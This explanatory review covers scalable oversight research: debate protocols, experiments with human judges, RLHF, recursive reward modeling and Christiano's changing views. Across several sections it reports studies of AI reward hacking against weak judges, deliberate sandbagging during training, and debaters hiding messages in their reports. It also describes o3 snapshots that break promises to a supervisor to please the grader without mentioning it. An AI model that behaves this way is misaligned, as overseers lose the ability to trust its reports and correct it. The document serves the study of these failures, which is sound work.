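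Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting questions, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last subclaim. Alice can earn a larger reward when Bob's estimates are less accurate.

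Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one point, and she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can hold his own on average with computing power comparable to Alice's. But the computation their proof allows Bob grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, so the guarantee is practical only for small splits.

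The new rules also make it harder for Alice to win when she is right, because Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims. She needs an argument that small errors won't overturn. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few flawed ones won't change the majority, but if only 50 out of 99 do, a single flawed study can. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, which makes it safer but less useful. An early version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

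*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same problems. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win by showing that her argument is too fragile, or he can pick a subclaim to continue with. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her, when most do not. She must be lying about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one of them at random.

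If the chance of following the lie is 1 in 4 at each of five levels of splitting, one debate catches it with probability 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 subclaims in each split, checking everything would mean looking at 9.5 billion subclaims. Debate needs far fewer human judgments than that, but 3,000 is still a lot for one question.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them. All earlier theory of debate does this, so further progress will probably require knowing more about human judges. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues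 (2026) proved in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few wrong verdicts from judges can lead to large errors in what an AI learns.

### Experiments with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters who could read the story defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotes. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge talked to one person who argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

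Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was worse than people at finding evidence. It was also worse at lying, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

These judges had no opinions about the stories beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who did have prior beliefs, about half of which were false. Their five experiments, with 507 people, used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known topics in science and technology. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from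 45.8% to 65.3%. Random guessing would get 50%, so a single person's verdict would still be a weak training signal.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe what they want to hear. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested a related weakness with 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to common biases, without changing the facts of the case. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study had too few judges to show an effect for any single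 type of bias.

The effect might be smaller in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's replies unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose the manipulation. A trained opponent would try to expose it, though training would also make the manipulator more skillful.

### Debate as a training method

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes training an AI through debate at Google DeepMind. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its rewards came from a weaker model acting as judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not have the correct answers. When the stronger model submitted its solutions without debate, it learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted (reward hacking),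 so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

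In early runs, however, the critic's replies kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. It beat correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so lying was easier than refuting a lie. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues thought debate training would probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restricted them.

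In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on coding and logic problems, without any training. Adding a critic improved the verdicts of three pairs and made no difference to the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate gets its power from following an argument through many rounds. But Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round did help when they made the judge weaker.

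### What developers would still have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate. They imagined an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
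2. Debaters that play this well make mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training keeps that fraction small while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. They knew of no reliable way to rule out that a model might deliberately avoid good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. The case also needs a protocol without obfuscated arguments and people whose judgments are reliable enough. Even then, it would cover only uses where a few mistakes are tolerable, which is a weaker goal than the worst-case security Christiano wanted in 2017.

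Correct verdicts might not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) pointed out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements and can choose the ones that serve some other aim. They studied this in a mathematical model based on the 2023 protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step and small inaccuracies don't make her lose the debate. By adjusting her reports slightly, she can pass the judge information unrelated to the question while still winning often enough. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

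Holland and colleagues proposed having Bob look for errors that persist over several rounds. This leaves Alice less room to skew her reports, but it gives the judge more work and does not stop every hidden message. Their result doesn't show how likely a trained debater is to behave this way. But a debater that did so against its user's interests would not be benign in Christiano's sense, even if every answer it gave was correct.

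## What became of the three ingredients, 2018 to 2026

Debate came directly out of the work on amplification, but some later oversight methods have a weaker connection to it. A method can resemble the 2017 scheme without descending from it. In 2018, Christiano wrote that he had introduced iterated amplification mostly as a tool for analysis, and that training methods would quite likely take this form even if nobody read his work. AlphaGo Zero and a similar method, expert iteration, had come out at around the same time as his posts.

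### Reward learning

Of the scheme's three ingredients, reward learning spread furthest, and Christiano's influence on it is easy to document. In June 2017, three months after his outline, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent in a game or a physics simulation and picked the one they preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices. If it gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

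P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For example, if R₁ is larger than R₂ by 1, the predicted chance is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices, while the agent learns to maximize this reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

In December 2021, Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he liked this technique because it was the most basic one available and made clear its main assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviors is better. In one of OpenAI's tests, people couldn't tell, because a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

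OpenAI later applied the technique to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has since become a standard part of training chatbots.

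### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described how learned rewards might work for tasks that people cannot judge. Their plan, written at DeepMind, assumes that an AI can learn what users want accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone gives the user nothing to examine. Leike and colleagues argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

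When a task is too complex for the user to judge, agents trained earlier in the same way can help. Suppose developers want an AI that designs bridges. They could first train simpler agents to estimate costs, simulate storms and look for weak joints, since a person can judge how well each of those jobs is done. With their help, the user can judge whole designs and train the bridge-designing AI, which might later help to judge something harder.

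This fits the pattern of amplification and distillation. The user and the helpers form the amplified overseer, and training on the learned reward is the distillation. Christiano agreed in 2018, but as he understood it, the DeepMind researchers had arrived at the approach mostly independently. Leike and colleagues cited his 2017 writing among the work that had helped them define the problem. They also wanted their method to be "scalable" and "economical", which closely matches two of his requirements. His documented influence is therefore more on how they stated the problem than on the idea of using agents to train agents.

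In recursive reward modeling, evaluators usually judge an action after seeing its results. This lets an agent use skills or intuitions that nobody could have explained in advance. Christiano pointed out in 2021 that it also requires a group of weaker agents to keep a stronger one in check, and that failure could be catastrophic. He expected developers to judge plans beforehand as well, so that the remaining risk would come only from dangerous plans that look safe.

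He also thought this might not go wrong until long after AI had transformed the world. He was not comfortable relying on that in his own research, because he wanted methods that he could not imagine ending badly in any case. Leike and colleagues were content with a "minimal viable product", good enough that developers could confidently call each new system more aligned than the current ones.

### Splitting up real tasks

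In the 2018 experiments on amplification, a handwritten algorithm split up toy problems. Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, studied whether people could split up ordinary reasoning in the same way. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and judged whether that step was valid.

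Participants exposed some of the false claims by spotting implausible steps. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. This problem didn't arise in the toy tasks, because the algorithm never misjudged a step. If people judged each step correctly 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would judge all the steps of a ten-step argument correctly only 35% of the time.

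Ought later had language models do the steps. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues looked for the step where a model was going wrong and split it into smaller ones. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about research papers in language processing. However, people had to work out the splits by hand for each kind of question.

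OpenAI combined decomposition with learned rewards in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which Christiano co-wrote. The books averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, but each time they only had to read a short text and its summary. At the upper levels, that text consisted of the model's earlier summaries, so people could judge the results without reading the book.

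Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently to be in its training data. People who had read the books rated the summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. About 5% of the summaries got a 6, close to the average for human-written ones, and about 15% got a 5. Many of the rest read like lists of events. The model summarizes each passage without access to later pages, so it can leave out details that matter 200 pages later, and those details are then missing from every summary built on that one.

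The book summarization experiment was a much more realistic test than the toy tasks, with human judges, rewards and a task that people care about. It still didn't test whether amplification can exceed human ability, since a person with enough time can read a book and summarize it better than the model did.

### Other ways to supervise a stronger AI

Some oversight methods keep the task whole. With AI-written critiques, a model points out possible flaws for a person to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that these critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's flawed answers, without strengthening the supervisor, and hope the model learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

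Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is close to the sequence of agents in Christiano's scheme. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent, and measured how the guard's chances depended on the difference in general ability. They expressed ability as an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

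From these results, they calculated the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed across a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances were lower still for larger gaps. The models had not been trained for these games, and a developer might combine several methods, so the figures are not forecasts for a real AI company. But they suggest that compounding errors in Christiano's induction are a serious practical problem and that the choice of oversight method matters a great deal.

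This becomes urgent when people can no longer judge an AI's work directly. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this had not really happened yet. Reviewers sometimes needed a model's help with long transcripts, but only because there was so much to read. Models have become much more capable since then. Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on debate, told Tom Reed in an interview that he expected OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all to rely on some version of scalable oversight, along with training a model's character and a lot of monitoring.

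### Why good oversight may not produce a benign agent

Yudkowsky warned in 2018 that even an overseer that always gives the right reward could train an agent with aims of its own. Researchers call this a problem of inner alignment, which means getting a trained AI to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Choosing a good objective is the problem of outer alignment. Reward learning and amplification mostly address the outer problem, and robustness, Christiano's third ingredient, has to address much of the inner one.

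Hubinger applied this distinction to amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), written when he was at MIRI. In one form of amplification, a model M learns to imitate a person who has M's help. The person also uses M, and tools for looking inside a neural network, to inspect each new version of M for deception. Since M only imitates the team of the person and M, the team should be at least as capable as M and able to detect deception by M.

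Hubinger saw two ways this could fail. First, M might find a more compact way to do what the team does and end up stronger than the team. Developers can't simply prevent this, because the method needs such compression to be competitive. Second, even an overseer stronger than M could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Once M starts deceiving people, it may also start hiding the evidence, so the inspections have to catch the deception almost immediately.

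Hubinger suggested checking for a simpler property, myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by how close it is to a fixed standard, regardless of the answer's effects, so it would have no incentive to deceive anyone for later gain. Myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of deception, although he did not claim that anyone could verify it yet.

Christiano doubted that the methods that eventually work would divide neatly into inner and outer parts. He told Filan that he preferred to separate low-stakes decisions from high-stakes ones. If no single decision can do much harm and the reward function is good, developers can keep retraining an AI as it makes mistakes. But an otherwise well-behaved AI might decide to start killing people once in a quadrillion decisions. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss that, and retraining afterwards would be too late.

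### Reward-seeking in a real training run

Alex Turner's objection to Christiano's case for prosaic AI was that a trained agent need not end up wanting reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related question, whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model were doing what their developers wanted or what they thought the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, would reward. The versions were snapshots from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

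These two normally look identical because the grader mostly rewards what developers want. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each snapshot on different sets of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Putting these claims in a prompt might not have worked, since a capable model could have recognized a test.

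Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run. The size of the trend varied by test.

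Reading the model's written reasoning would not catch all of this. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of cases, then, the model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

The results cast doubt on the step in Christiano's induction from a benign overseer to a benign agent. Reinforcement learning can apparently teach an agent to follow whoever scores it, and such an agent will look benign as long as the scores match what people want. More varied training may not help because, as Højmark and colleagues noted, an agent that correctly guesses the grader's wishes scores just as well as an aligned one. In Christiano's scheme, the agent that follows its grader would then help judge its successor.

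But the run did not test Christiano's scheme, because it had no amplified overseer and Højmark and colleagues did not vary the quality of the grading. A better overseer would leave fewer cases where pleasing the grader means ignoring the user. The promise test also compared only two stages of one run, and both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early snapshot keep its promise more often than before. The method could not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or, more worryingly, as a means to some other goal. So the study shows that one of the failures Christiano had to rule out can develop in practice, but not that it would occur despite his safeguards.

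### Christiano's later views

In 2021, a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano answered that it was a plausible way to train superhuman AI, but that nobody had fully worked it out and various versions were unsatisfactory in some way. He still thought that a tree of subquestions could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could handle alone. But it now seemed to him that the models' ability limited its size, much as obfuscated arguments limit debate. A model might also know things that people cannot check, even with a lot of help.

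These problems led him to an approach called imitative generalization. An AI looks for written notes that people find plausible and that would help them predict known facts. For instance, the notes might explain how to recognize a disease in lung scans that doctors have already diagnosed. A second model then learns to answer new questions as people would if they had the notes. Christiano considered this a close relative of amplification, with very similar assumptions, and said it clearly didn't handle every case either.

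By the end of that year, he was working on how to extract what a model knows without also getting whatever goals it has. He described to Filan an AI that predicts videos of the future so that people can choose the future they like best. The AI could set up a nice village in front of the camera while the rest of the world goes badly. It would have to represent what lies outside the picture somewhere in its network, and Christiano wanted a way to extract that knowledge. This is harder if, for example, the AI thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of cats and dogs. He was still interested in having AIs help people judge increasingly hard questions as the AIs improved, which is the basic idea of amplification.

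Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he gave a series of lectures in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that both men called RLHF, which Christiano had helped invent, a "temporary band-aid" because it rewards an AI for getting high scores and doesn't teach it to want to help. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also warned that AIs can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

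That month, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%. Patel (2026) summarized his views in *Paul Christiano*, writing that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. The hope is that AIs will find a solution themselves.

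There is some evidence that AI agents can help with alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. If an AI proposed a new oversight method, people would have to judge its safety without a benchmark, a kind of judgment that amplification was supposed to make possible.
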